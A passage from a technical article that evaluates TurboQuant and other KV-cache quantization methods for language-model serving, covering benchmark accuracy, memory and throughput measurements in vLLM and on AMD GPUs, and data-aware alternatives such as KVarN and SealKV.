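| Uncompressed | 16 | 61.1 | 62.2 | 82.6 | 84.9 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| KIVI | 2.3 | 55.5 | 57.8 | 77.8 | 74.4 | 86.4 | 74.6 |
| QuaRot | 2.3 | 56.7 | 58.9 | 78.9 | 77.0 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| TurboQuant in vLLM | 4.5–4.6 | 48.9 | 52.2 | 77.0 | 74.2 | 86.2 | 88.0 |
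| KVarN | 2.3 | 60.0 | 61.7 | 79.2 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 88.2 |

*Percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs. Phi-4 is the reasoning version with 14 billion parameters. HumanEval contains programming problems.*

On AIME24, TurboQuant lost 10 to 12 points and scored lower than KIVI and QuaRot, which used about half as many bits. This reverses the order in Google's tests. But AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gap between TurboQuant and KIVI is about two problems. KIVI's scores for Qwen3-4B also varied by almost 7 points between runs. On HumanEval, TurboQuant did as well as KIVI with Qwen3-4B and much better with Phi-4.

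The comparison also gives the 2-bit methods an advantage. Muller and colleagues kept the first few tokens and the most recent ones at full precision for these methods, whereas vLLM's TurboQuant compresses tokens as they arrive. The first tokens often receive a lot of attention whatever the text, and KIVI's developers had already shown that leaving recent tokens uncompressed raises accuracy considerably.

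On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.1 percent without compression, 70.9 with KIVI and 66.5 with TurboQuant. Muller and colleagues also tested line retrieval, in which the model has to find one line in a list of 100 to 600. With 600 lines, Qwen3-4B scored 90 percent with the full cache and 85 with TurboQuant, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 92 percent with the full cache and 83 with TurboQuant.

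On Phi-4, however, TurboQuant scored only 53 to 57 percent on line retrieval, while the full cache scored at least 95 percent. The other quantizers did much better, and TurboQuant did well on HumanEval with the reasoning version of the same model, so the failure may come from a fault in vLLM's code rather than a general weakness of the method.

The PolarQuant in the *KVarN* tables converts only keys to polar coordinates and is unrelated to Google's method of the same name. Its results, such as 52.2 percent on AIME24 with Qwen3-4B, don't apply to Google's method.

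Neither vLLM's study nor the tests by Muller and colleagues used the paper's split between outlier channels and the rest. Their results show that 3-bit keys in vLLM are inadequate for long reasoning, but not how the paper's 3.5-bit version would perform on the same problems.

### Why long answers and long contexts expose more errors

A typical LongBench task has a long prompt and a short answer. The benchmark's standard settings limit answers to 512 tokens, and many tasks need only a few words. In Muller and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B generated an average of 3,900 tokens for each MATH500 problem and 12,500 for each AIME24 problem.

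A longer answer gives the model more chances to go wrong. If compression caused one fatal mistake in every 100,000 generated tokens, it would spoil 0.5 percent of 512-token answers, 4 percent of 3,900-token answers and 12 percent of 12,500-token answers. This calculation ignores that models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, but it shows that an error rate too low to show up in LongBench scores could noticeably lower a score on AIME.

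Errors also build up while a model generates text. In tests, the cache is often compressed only after the model has processed the whole prompt, so the keys and values are exact until then. During generation, the model computes each new token from the compressed cache. This makes one layer's attention output slightly wrong, so the next layer computes slightly wrong keys and values. Quantizing these adds more error, and the model uses the result for all later tokens.

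To measure this effect without waiting for a model to write long answers, Muller and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B an existing text in blocks and compressed the cache after each block, so the model processed every later block with compressed keys and values. They compared the error in the attention outputs with the error from compressing the cache for the whole text at once. Errors accumulated in the block-by-block test, and KVarN's advantage over KIVI grew with the length of the text.

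They trace KIVI's largest errors to keys whose reconstructions have the wrong length. The squared error of a key *k* splits into one part for length and another for direction:

$$\lVert k-\hat k\rVert^2 = \left(\lVert k\rVert-\lVert\hat k\rVert\right)^2 + 2\,\lVert k\rVert\,\lVert\hat k\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

Here θ is the angle between the key and its reconstruction. Restoring the 5 percent of keys with the largest errors to full precision improved the model's predictions more than restoring the other 95 percent, even though the 95 percent contained more of the total squared error. A low MSE therefore doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because a few keys with large errors can cause most of the accuracy loss.

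This fault in KIVI can't explain the results for TurboQuant, which stores the length of each key separately. At 3 bits, a typical TurboQuant-mse reconstruction is 1.7 percent too short, which accounts for less than 1 percent of its squared error. vLLM's norm correction removes this length error. Almost all of TurboQuant's error in keys is in their direction, and errors in direction can also build up across layers and tokens.

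Mistakes can also make answers longer. With TurboQuant, the average AIME24 answer grew by 9 percent for Qwen3-4B and 11 percent for Phi-4. The longer answers use up a small part of the memory that compression saves.

Long contexts make mistakes more likely even when the answer is short, because attention is divided among more tokens. In a test such as MRCR, some of those tokens belong to passages that closely resemble the right one, so a small error in the attention scores can make the model choose the wrong passage.

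Other low-bit formats also harm predictions more toward the end of a long text. *CarrierKV* (2026), which presents a chip design for running language models on small devices, reports results for Qwen3-4B on a 32,000-token text. Storing keys in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format, raised perplexity by 0.80 in the first 4,000 tokens and by 1.07 in the last 4,000. With FP8 keys, the increases were 0.10 and 0.27.

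### Tests at 2 bits

Later in 2026, several groups used TurboQuant or a similar method as a baseline for new 2-bit quantizers. Google's researchers never recommended a bit-width that low, even with extra bits for outlier channels.

In September, *WUSH-KV* (2026) tested a "TurboQuant-style" Hadamard transform on four benchmarks with long answers, including LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 0 percent on two of them and 16 to 19 percent on the others. It used up its token budget in at least two-thirds of its attempts on each benchmark, so it often didn't reach an answer. A larger Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, scored about 1 percent or less on three of the benchmarks.

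In the same month, *OmniKVQuant* (2026) tested 2-bit TurboQuant on Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes sound, images and video as well as text. TurboQuant kept 58.5 percent of the uncompressed model's performance on multiple-choice questions and 43.6 percent on writing captions. A quantizer designed for the different kinds of tokens in such a model, also at 2 bits, kept 90.6 and 83.4 percent. A fixed codebook can therefore lose much more accuracy than necessary at 2 bits, even when no method at that width matches the full cache.

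## How much memory and time it saves in practice

TurboQuant shrinks a 16-bit cache by a factor of 4 at 4 bits per number, where most tests show only a small loss of accuracy. The factor rises to 4.6 at 3.5 bits, 5.3 at 3 bits and 6.4 at 2.5 bits. Google's claim of at least 6 times less memory holds only at 2.5 bits, where the TurboQuant paper reports some loss of accuracy.

Zandieh and Mirrokni don't state in the blog post which format they used as the baseline for the sixfold memory reduction. Their speed claim uses 32-bit keys as the baseline. A sixfold reduction from 32 bits would only require compressing each number to 5.3 bits, but serving programs normally keep the cache in 16 bits.

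### Why the measured savings are smaller

vLLM offers four versions of TurboQuant. Three of them compress keys to 3 or 4 bits, and the fourth keeps keys in FP8. The stored lengths, scales and offsets reduce the savings, as do the four layers that vLLM leaves at 16 bits, especially in models with few layers:

| Bits for keys / values | Bytes per key and value | Factor in a compressed layer | Whole cache, Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Whole cache, Qwen3-30B-A3B (48 layers) | Whole cache, Llama-3.3-70B (80 layers) | Increase in perplexity |
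|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 16 | 512 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 8 / 4 | 196 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| 4 / 4 | 134 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.7% |
| 3 / 4 | 118 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 10.6% |
| 3 / 3 | 102 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 20.6% |

*Factors calculated from the storage formulas in vLLM's code, for heads with 128 coordinates. The perplexity figures come from vLLM's documentation.*

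In vLLM's study, Red Hat researchers measured capacity gains of 2.3 to 3.7 times for Qwen3-30B-A3B on two H100s. A calculation that includes the stored constants and the four uncompressed layers gives 2.3 to 3.8 times, so these explain almost all of the difference between the measured gains and those implied by the nominal bit-widths.

Compressing the remaining four layers would save more memory, but according to vLLM's documentation, doing so with 3-bit keys lowers Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, by about 30 points.

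### What the eightfold speedup measures

Google's eightfold speedup is only for computing attention scores, and it compares 4-bit keys with 32-bit ones. The GPU reads an eighth as much data with 4-bit keys, so if reading the keys is the bottleneck, eightfold is about the largest speedup possible from shrinking them. Compared with the 16-bit keys that models normally use, the limit would be about fourfold.

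VentureBeat's headline, *Google's new TurboQuant algorithm speeds up AI memory 8x*, presents this narrow result as a general one, but the GPU also has to read the values and the model's weights to generate a token.

In the earlier example of Llama-3.1-8B with 100,000 tokens of context, the GPU reads 16.1 GB of weights and 13.1 GB of cache in each decode step, or 29.2 GB in total. Storing only the keys at 4 bits would reduce the total to 24.3 GB and make the step 1.2 times faster. Storing both keys and values at 4 bits would reduce the total to 19.3 GB. At the H100's full bandwidth, the step would then take 5.8 milliseconds instead of 8.7, which is 1.5 times faster.

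Real steps also include other work. In the timings by Kübler and colleagues, a step with 100,000 tokens of cache took 10.8 milliseconds, of which the cache accounted for 4.4. If a 4-bit cache cut that part to a quarter, the step would take 7.5 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.4. Both estimates leave out the time needed to unpack the indices.

The possible speedup grows when a GPU serves several long conversations at once. With four conversations of 100,000 tokens each, the total falls from 68.5 GB to 29.2 GB, and the maximum speedup rises to 2.3 times.

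TurboQuant doesn't speed up the first pass over a prompt. vLLM computes attention for a new prompt from the original keys and values, and stores compressed copies for later. If it has to process a long prompt in pieces, it reads the keys and values of the earlier pieces from the compressed cache when it processes the later ones.

### Room for more conversations

The gain in capacity is larger than the gain in speed. With Llama-3.1-8B, an 80 GB H100 can hold four conversations of 100,000 tokens at 16 bits per number, nine in FP8, and 19 at exactly 4 bits. With vLLM's 4-bit version it can hold 13, because each conversation takes 4.6 GB instead of 3.3 GB.

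Serving more conversations at once also increases total output. With four uncompressed conversations, each step reads 68.5 GB, takes at least 20.4 milliseconds and produces four tokens, or 196 tokens per second. With 19 conversations at 4 bits, each step reads 78.3 GB, takes 23.4 milliseconds and produces 19 tokens, or about 810 per second. Each user waits slightly longer for each token, but the GPU produces about four times as many tokens per second. The 810 figure is an upper limit because it again assumes that unpacking takes no time.

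### Slower tokens but shorter queues in vLLM

Unpacking takes a lot of time in vLLM. The Red Hat researchers found that every version of TurboQuant in vLLM 0.20.2 reduced throughput, the number of tokens a server processes per second. Zandieh and Mirrokni, by contrast, write that TurboQuant "incurs negligible runtime overhead" and runs faster than the original models.

They measured total throughput with 200 prompts of 256 to 4,096 tokens. To measure latency, the time to complete a fixed set of requests, they used 1,024-token prompts and 256-token answers in batches of 1 to 64. They also sent 300 requests at different rates, including all at once, to see how the server handled a burst.

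| Measurement | FP8 compared with BF16 | TurboQuant compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput, Qwen3-30B-A3B | About the same | 73–80% |
| Throughput, Llama-3.3-70B | About the same | 66–75% |
| Latency, Qwen3-30B-A3B | About the same | 10–60% longer |
| Latency, Llama-3.3-70B | About the same | 10–68% longer |
| Time per token in a burst, Llama-3.3-70B | Almost half | 1.5–2.5 times as long |

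*Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on two H100s and Llama-3.3-70B on four. The ranges cover vLLM's four versions of TurboQuant.*

The versions with the fewest bits had the lowest throughput, although they read the least data. The Red Hat researchers attribute the slowdown to converting the stored indices back to BF16, a step that FP8 avoids. This work grows with the amount of cache the GPU reads. On Llama-3.3-70B, the slowdown tended to increase with batch size.

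In the burst test, TurboQuant helped when cache memory was short. With a BF16 cache, Llama-3.3-70B ran out of cache memory and new requests had to queue. The slowest 1 percent of requests waited about 17 seconds or more for their first token. TurboQuant lowered that threshold to under 3.5 seconds because more requests fitted in memory at once. FP8 lowered it to about 1.3 seconds. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had more memory to spare, TurboQuant did not shorten any queue and made the wait up to twice as long.

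These tests used short prompts, so TurboQuant could save little time by reading less data. For Llama-3.3-70B, 64 requests of 1,280 tokens each fill about 27 GB of cache, while the weights take up 141 GB. Even if unpacking took no time, vLLM's 4-bit version could have cut the reading time for such a step by only about 11 percent. The results show how much time the conversion took in this software, but not how TurboQuant performs with prompts of 100,000 tokens.

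The researchers recommend FP8 as the default. They see no significant advantage in TurboQuant with 8-bit keys and 4-bit values, which multiplies capacity by only 2.4, compared with 2 for FP8. They consider the 4-bit version useful when memory is the main constraint, and recommend BF16 when memory is plentiful.

### How AMD reduced the cost of unpacking

Part of the slowdown comes from the software. Chakrabarti and colleagues at AMD rewrote the kernels, the GPU programs that unpack the cache and compute attention. In June 2026 they tested the new kernels with MiniMax-M2.5 on two AMD MI355X GPUs, so the company was measuring its own products.

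Three changes account for most of the improvement:

- vLLM's original kernel read the cache separately for each query head, even though six query heads in MiniMax-M2.5 share each key-value head. The new kernels read it once for the whole group. Together with merging the code for prefill and decode, this made attention during decode about 2.5 times faster.
- The original kernel looked up centroids one at a time. A byte holds two 4-bit indices, so AMD's engineers prepared a table of all 256 pairs of centroids, which gives the GPU two numbers with each lookup.
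- The later kernels keep queries in BF16 instead of converting them to 32 bits, do more of the arithmetic on the GPU's matrix units, and keep more intermediate results in the fastest memory on the chip.

In tests on two models, these and other changes made the attention kernel 7.6 to 12.7 times faster. The speedup for the whole system was smaller, up to 3.6 times, because attention is only part of the work.

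| Cache and kernel | Throughput with 8,000-token prompts | Throughput with 32,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 100% | 100% |
| FP8 | 108% | 138% |
| TurboQuant, vLLM's original kernel | 32% | – |
| TurboQuant, AMD's fastest kernel | 95% | 116% |

*MiniMax-M2.5 with 64 simultaneous requests and answers of 1,000 tokens.*

AMD's fastest kernel removed most of the slowdown at 8,000 tokens and was faster than BF16 at 32,000. Other 4-bit formats can also be fast. Balın reports that SealKV's decode throughput peaked at 2.81 times that of BF16. FP8 was still faster than TurboQuant in both of AMD's comparisons, even though FP8 reads about 1.6 times as much cache data for this model.

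### Agents that return to the same conversation

AMD's largest gains came from workloads that need the same cache repeatedly. An agent typically sends the model its whole history at every turn, plus a small amount of new text. The server only has to process the new text if it still has the cache from the previous turn, but it has to repeat the prefill for the whole history if it deleted that cache to make room.

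A small difference in capacity can therefore have a large effect. Suppose four conversations take turns on a server that has room for only three of their caches. If the server always deletes the least recently used cache, it deletes each one just before that conversation's next turn, so every turn requires a full prefill. With room for all four, the server never has to repeat a prefill.

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested 100 conversations, with 32 active at a time. Each conversation began with about 27,000 tokens and ran for six rounds, each adding 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. With FP8, only 5.3 percent of the reusable tokens were still in the cache when needed, and the median wait for a first token was 13.9 seconds. With 4-bit TurboQuant, 67.7 percent were still there, and the median wait fell to 0.89 seconds. Total throughput rose by a factor of 1.63. TurboQuant beat FP8 in this test because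 it avoided repeated prefills, which saved far more time than unpacking took.

*4-bit KV Caching in LMCache* (Rana, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to caches that don't fit on the GPU. LMCache is an open-source program that moves parts of the cache to the server's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower, and copies them back when a conversation resumes. Rana and colleagues changed LMCache to handle the two kinds of layer in vLLM's version of TurboQuant. In MiniMax-M2.5, 58 layers use 134 bytes for each token and head, while four layers use 512. Because of those four layers, the whole cache shrinks by 3.2 times rather than the nominal 3.8.

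For 20 minutes, they replayed recorded sessions of a coding agent with 32 simultaneous users and contexts of about 100,000 tokens. Both versions had the same amount of GPU memory for the cache and 128 GB of ordinary memory:

| Measurement | BF16 | 4-bit TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens held in GPU memory | 201,280 | 648,064 |
| Share of tokens found in the cache | 75.2% | 86.8% |
| Data copied between the two memories | 3.30 TB | 1.94 TB |
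| Wait for first token, exceeded by 5% of requests | 140 s | 53 s |
| Requests completed | 189 | 385 |

TurboQuant doubled the number of completed requests, but Rana and colleagues designed the test to show its benefit when GPU memory is short. They limited that memory so that the conversations would not fit. BF16 made up most of the difference in completed requests when they gave it 256 GB of ordinary memory, but its long waits remained.

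Rana and colleagues also compared TurboQuant with FP8, a stronger competitor, by repeating the test with smaller amounts of ordinary memory. TurboQuant completed more requests when the server had 17 or 34 GB, because the FP8 cache didn't fit and the server kept repeating prefills. At 68 GB both caches fitted, and FP8 completed more. AMD again ran these tests on its own GPUs, but published the software and test script so that others with the same hardware can repeat them.

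### When compression pays

Red Hat and AMD tested different situations, so their results are compatible. Red Hat's speed tests used short, unrelated prompts, while AMD's agents repeatedly returned to long ones. TurboQuant is worth using mainly when the cache would not fit in memory at FP8.

In the Llama-3.1-8B example, FP8 is the better choice for up to nine conversations of 100,000 tokens each because it is faster and usually at least as accurate. For 10 to 13 conversations, vLLM's 4-bit version of TurboQuant can keep them all in GPU memory. With FP8, some would have to wait, or the server would have to delete and rebuild their caches. Beyond 13, TurboQuant still keeps more conversations in GPU memory than FP8, but the server needs ordinary memory or another GPU for the rest.

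Compression helps little when prompts are short and users are few. In Kübler and colleagues' tests of single requests to Llama-3.1-8B, even FP8 made decoding faster than BF16 only beyond about 7,000 tokens of context.

TurboQuant saves less memory overall on models that use ordinary attention in only some of their layers. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses it in 10 of its 40 layers. The other 30 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache, so TurboQuant can compress only the cache in those 10. vLLM compresses all 10, because leaving four uncompressed would give up about 40 percent of the savings.

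Kimi K2.5 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which already stores a compact shared vector for each token instead of separate keys and values for each head. AMD's version of TurboQuant doesn't support MLA, and Chakrabarti and colleagues list the model as a poor fit.

### Which systems use TurboQuant

vLLM is the main serving program with built-in support. Its developers merged the code on 15 April 2026, according to *turboquant plus vllm*, the page of a community package that had previously provided a similar feature. TurboQuant then appeared in version 0.20.0. The release notes from vLLM advertise a "2-bit KV cache" with four times the capacity, but the code offers only the four versions described above, none of which uses 2 bits.

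vLLM's documentation also credits other researchers for the technique. It describes vLLM's version as a special case of HIGGS, an earlier method that combines rotation with an optimised codebook, and cites a method from early 2025 that had already applied this approach to the KV cache.

The name TurboQuant covers different methods on different hardware. On Apple's chips, vLLM has an option that stores keys at 8 bits and values at 3 by default. It uses Lloyd–Max centroids for the values and ordinary scaled rounding for the keys, the reverse of vLLM's main version. For vLLM on Amazon's Trainium chips, AWS lists only one compressed cache format, FP8. AMD provides its faster kernels in a separate package. A community project called TurboQuant+ ports the method to llama.cpp, and an earlier change by ggerganov added the rotations to llama.cpp itself.

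TurboQuant is also used in vector search, where a database can compress its vectors once and search them many times. According to Mellor's *Qdrant and TurboQuant compression* (2026), the vector database company Qdrant offers a compression scheme based on TurboQuant.

In Google's announcement, Zandieh and Mirrokni name the cache of "models like Gemini" as a major application of TurboQuant, but they don't say whether Gemini or any other Google language model uses it. For vector search, Google's GINGER library does include a version of TurboQuant.

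### The fall in memory-chip shares

Google's announcement also affected the stock market. According to Ben-Basat and colleagues, Investing.com published a report credited to Reuters on 25 March 2026, the day after the blog post, that shares in Samsung Electronics had fallen 4.8 percent and SK Hynix 5.9 percent. Micron, SanDisk, Western Digital and Seagate fell 3 to 6 percent. Seoul Economic Daily linked the sell-off to fears that AI systems would need fewer advanced memory chips, but also reported the counterargument that cheaper AI could increase demand over time. Operators could use the memory they save to serve more people or offer longer contexts.

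## What is given up by ignoring the data

Because TurboQuant's codebook is fixed, developers can use the method without collecting sample text, and the codebook fits no worse when the language or subject is unfamiliar. But unlike data-aware methods, TurboQuant can't use the regularities of real caches to save space. Some data-aware methods need calibration, in which a developer uses sample text to choose settings in advance. Others compute their settings from the cache while the model runs.

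If a method can predict part of a key, it can subtract the prediction and quantize only the remainder. Suppose the predicted part holds a share *p* of the key's squared length. The squared error then shrinks by a factor of 1 − *p*, which is worth about

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits per coordinate. Predicting half of the squared length saves 0.5 bits, and predicting three-quarters saves 1 bit. Without prediction, even an ideal code could save only 0.46 bits at 2 bits per coordinate, because of the limit for arbitrary vectors.

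### Regularities in real caches

KIVI plots outlier channels, which are one regularity in the data. A channel that stays near 10 across tokens has a stable offset, which a method can store once for many tokens.

Consecutive layers are related too. Each transformer layer adds its output to the representation it received, so the next layer computes its keys and values from similar numbers.

Some parts of the cache also matter more than others. *AnTKV* (2025) quantizes the cache of the open model Mistral-7B to 1 bit per number and reports that tokens contribute unequally to accuracy. *Kitty* (Xia, Wu and colleagues) ranks key channels by sensitivity and keeps a small fraction of them at higher precision.

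*Block-GTQ* (2026) applies the same idea to TurboQuant. It divides each key into segments, rotates each one as TurboQuant-mse does, and gives some segments more bits than others, which extends the split between outlier channels and the rest. However, its software stores every 1- to 4-bit index in a 4-bit slot, so giving a segment fewer than 4 bits doesn't yet save memory.

### Why rotation keeps a shared offset

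Suppose two keys are (6.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (5.5, 2.5, −0.5, −0.5). Their average, (6, 2, 0, 0), is the offset they share, and each key differs from it by a vector of length 1. The Hadamard matrix from the earlier examples turns the offset into (4, 2, 4, 2). This spreads out the large first coordinate, but the offset's length is still 6.3, and both rotated keys contain the full rotated offset.

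| | Key A | Key B |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated key | 4.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2.5 | 3.5, 1.5, 4.5, 1.5 |
| Stored indices | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| Squared error | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Rotated key after subtracting the average | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
| Stored indices | 3, 3, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3, 0 |
| Squared error | 0.26 | 0.26 |

*TurboQuant-mse at 2 bits per coordinate, with and without subtracting the average first.*

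Without the subtraction, both keys get the same four indices and differ only in their stored lengths. After the subtraction, the keys are much shorter and get opposite indices.

The query (1, −1, 1, 1) has inner products of 6 and 2 with these keys, so key A should get 88 percent of the attention weight. If TurboQuant quantizes the keys directly, key A gets 54 percent, nearly the same as the other key. Subtracting the offset before quantizing, then adding back its inner product with the query, gives key A 95 percent.

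Storing an offset for only two keys would take too much space. If 128 tokens share a 16-bit offset for each channel, the offsets add an eighth of a bit per number. By the formula above, that is worthwhile if the offset accounts for more than about 16 percent of the keys' squared length.

An offset that all keys share doesn't affect attention, because it adds the same amount to every score and leaves the softmax weights unchanged. But TurboQuant's error grows with the full length of each key vector, including the offset.

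In most models, however, rotary position embedding (RoPE) keeps the cached keys from sharing one fixed offset. RoPE encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its key, each pair at its own speed. An offset that was the same for all tokens before the rotation points in a different direction for each token afterwards. As *CarrierKV* explains, subtracting a fixed vector then removes only the part of the offset that doesn't rotate.

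Neighbouring tokens still share most of the offset. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 40 of the 64 pairs turn by less than 0.01 radians per token. Over 128 tokens, such a pair turns by less than 75 degrees, so the average keeps at least 93 percent of the offset's length in that pair. Over 100,000 tokens, a pair that turns by 0.01 radians per token makes about 160 full turns, so its average is close to zero. This favours a separate offset for each block of tokens. *CarrierKV* instead subtracts one vector per head before RoPE. When the chip reads a key, it recalculates that vector's contribution to the score from the token's position.

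Rotation can make a strong offset more harmful. NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, gives each small block of coordinates its own scale, so a strong offset in a few coordinates affects only the blocks that contain them. A Hadamard rotation spreads the offset over all the blocks. *CarrierKV* reports that storing Qwen3-4B's keys in NVFP4 raised perplexity on 32,000 tokens of text by 0.92 without rotation and by 3.50 with it. On RULER, a set of long-context tasks, rotation lowered the score from 79.4 to 57.7.

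These figures don't apply directly to TurboQuant, which uses a different codebook. But *CarrierKV* found that the offset dominates the keys in Qwen3's first layers, which may be one reason Qwen3-4B does so badly on GSM8K when vLLM compresses all its layers.

### What calibrated methods learn in advance

KVQuant (Hooper and colleagues, 2024) uses sample text to learn the range of each key channel and an unevenly spaced codebook for each layer. Because it already has the ranges, it can quantize a new key immediately, whereas KIVI has to wait for a group of tokens to set a channel's range. KVQuant quantizes keys before RoPE, when their channels are more regular, and keeps about 1 percent of the numbers at full precision.

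Each of these steps adds computation or storage. Developers have to repeat the calibration for every model, and the GPU has to apply RoPE to the stored keys whenever it reads them. KVQuant also has to store the position of each full-precision number. If a number and its position together take 32 bits, keeping 1 percent of the numbers this way adds an average of about 0.3 bits per number.

"Cache Me If You Must" (Shutova, Malinovskii and colleagues, 2025) uses the similarity between layers. Its method learns linear formulas that predict a layer's keys and values, mainly from those of the previous layer, and quantizes only the difference between the prediction and the true numbers. Calibration takes 1 to 6 hours on one GPU, even for a model with 70 billion parameters. On Llama 3.2 models, the method increased perplexity by less than 1 percent at 2 to 2.5 bits per number.

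Prediction also takes arithmetic. In Llama-3.1-8B, a layer's keys contain 1,024 numbers per token, so predicting the next layer's keys with a full linear formula takes about 2 million operations per token. An H100 would take at least 6.6 milliseconds per decode step to do this for 100,000 tokens and 31 layers, but only 3.9 milliseconds to read the whole uncompressed cache.

Finn (2026), in *Speculative KV coding*, predicts the cache with a second model that reads the same prompt but needs less compute. An arithmetic coder, which gives short codes to likely values, then stores the corrections. This shrinks an FP8 cache by up to about 4 times with no further loss. The second model has to process the prompt again before anyone can decode the cache, so the method suits storing or moving caches better than reading them at every step.

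Finn's method works because a model's weights and its prompt completely determine the cache. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* makes the related argument about TurboQuant that Shannon's limit for separate vectors doesn't apply to compressing the cache as a sequence. At the extreme, a server could store only the text's tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, a token takes 17 bits, while its keys and values take 131,072 bytes. But recovering the cache from the tokens requires a full prefill, which is the work the cache exists to avoid.

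Another risk of calibration is that real prompts may not resemble the samples. In *NSNQuant*, Son, Choi and Yoo (2025) found that an existing vector quantizer for the cache was vulnerable to this mismatch. Their method avoids calibration by normalising the cache to fit a fixed codebook.

Some newer methods calibrate the rotation instead of the codebook. *FlagRot* (2026) quantizes each key three times: without rotation, with each piece of the key rotated separately, and with the whole key rotated. It keeps the version with the smallest error, using weights from four text samples to count errors more heavily if they would affect typical queries. Recording the choice takes only 5 bits for a key with 128 coordinates split into pieces of 32. Together AI's OSCAR computes a rotation in advance for 2-bit caches, according to *Together AI Trims KV Cache for Open Weight Models*.

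### SealKV and trellis-coded quantization

SealKV, which Balın published in December 2026, adapts to the cache without calibration. It divides the cache into blocks of consecutive tokens and waits until a block is complete. It then subtracts each channel's offset for that block and compresses the remainder with trellis-coded quantization. Waiting lets it calculate the offset and keeps slow compression from delaying the newest token.

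Trellis-coded quantization gives each number more possible values than its own bits could distinguish. To decode a number, the GPU takes the last *L* bits of the stored stream, some of which belong to earlier numbers, and a fixed rule turns them into a value. Here is a small example with one bit per number and *L* = 2:

| Previous bit | Value if the new bit is 0 | Value if the new bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
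| 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Starting from a previous bit of 0, the computer can store 0.4, 1.2 and −0.6 as the bits 1, 1 and 0. These decode to 0.5, 1.5 and −0.5, with a total squared error of 0.11. TurboQuant's 1-bit codebook would round the same numbers to 0.8, 0.8 and −0.8, with an error of 0.36. Some sequences fit the trellis less well, but a well-designed trellis has a smaller error on average.

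Each choice limits the next. If the numbers are −0.4 and −1.4, the nearest available value to −0.4 is 0.5, but choosing it leaves only −0.5 and 1.5 for −1.4. The total squared error is then at best 1.62. Choosing −1.5 for both numbers reduces it to 1.22, even though −1.5 is farther from −0.4 than 0.5 is.

The encoder therefore has to compare whole sequences. The Viterbi algorithm does this by keeping the best sequence found so far for every possible combination of the last *L* bits. With *L* = 16 there are 65,536 combinations, and each bit removed from *L* halves the work. Decoding is much quicker because it uses only one combination per number. Every number also starts at a known place in the stream, so a GPU can decode many at once.

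The search was once too slow for a cache. In *Computed Permutation Trellis Coding*, Balın describes a GPU encoder that is 2,400 times as fast as the one released for QTIP, a 2024 method, at equal quality. A new decoding rule reaches the same quality with *L* five bits smaller, which makes the search 32 times as fast, and better GPU code accounts for the remaining factor of 75. SealKV also shortens *L*, because it affects encoding time far more than quality.

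The trellis code itself is data-oblivious. At 4 bits, Balın's version with *L* = 16 comes 0.57 bits closer to the theoretical limit than TurboQuant-mse. The formula at the start of this section suggests that subtracting an offset gains more than this trellis if the offset accounts for more than 55 percent of the squared length.

Balın's results suggest offsets matter a great deal in some models. Subtracting them raised the scores of three existing quantizers by up to 32 points in retrieval tests on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. SealKV lost almost no accuracy at 3 bits or more. At its 2-bit setting, it used about 2.4 bits per number including overhead, which is 6.6 times less memory than BF16. The smallest loss at that setting was 0.37 points, on Qwen3-14B.

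SealKV's GPU programs read the codes directly and reconstruct the numbers in registers, the GPU's fastest storage. Writing the reconstructed numbers to memory first would cause more than twice the memory traffic of an uncompressed cache, because the GPU would read 2 bits, write 16 and read those 16 again for each number.

In vLLM with 64,000 tokens of context, SealKV's peak decode throughput was 2.81 times that of BF16 at 4 bits and 3.44 times at 2 bits. Halving the bits raised throughput by only 22 percent because part of each step doesn't depend on the size of the cache. Balın reports in the abstract that SealKV beat every baseline in accuracy at 2 bits and in throughput, but doesn't name the baselines. AMD's fastest TurboQuant kernel reached 1.16 times the throughput of BF16 in a different test with contexts half as long, so the two figures can't be used to calculate how much faster SealKV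 is.

*MiSTiQ* (Gordon, Dikstein et al., 2026) also uses a trellis for the cache, but replaces the full search with beam search, which keeps only the most promising sequences. Its decoder produces numbers in low-precision formats that hardware can multiply directly. This avoids the conversion to BF16 that slows down TurboQuant in vLLM.

### Tests of KVarN and other data-aware methods

KVarN, from Huawei, adapts the scale of the numbers to each block. It rotates each key and collects the keys of 128 tokens in a table with one row per channel and one column per token. Muller and colleagues then divide the rows and columns by factors that make the numbers in each vary by about the same amount. Adjusting the rows disturbs the columns, so they repeat the process, eight times in their speed test. They then round the numbers to 2 bits. Two 8-bit scales and a 16-bit offset for every 128 numbers bring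 the total to 2.25 bits per number.

The adjustment takes little time. For Qwen3-4B, it took 1.9 milliseconds per block, compared with 1,050 milliseconds for generating the block's 128 tokens.

Muller and colleagues compared KVarN with QuaRot, KVQuant, Kitty and vLLM's 3-bit version of TurboQuant:

| Method | Bits per number | AIME24 | MATH500 | HumanEval | IFEval | 600-line retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
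| KVarN | 2.3 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5 |
| QuaRot | 2.3 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 7 |
| Kitty | 2.4 | 7.8 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 11 |
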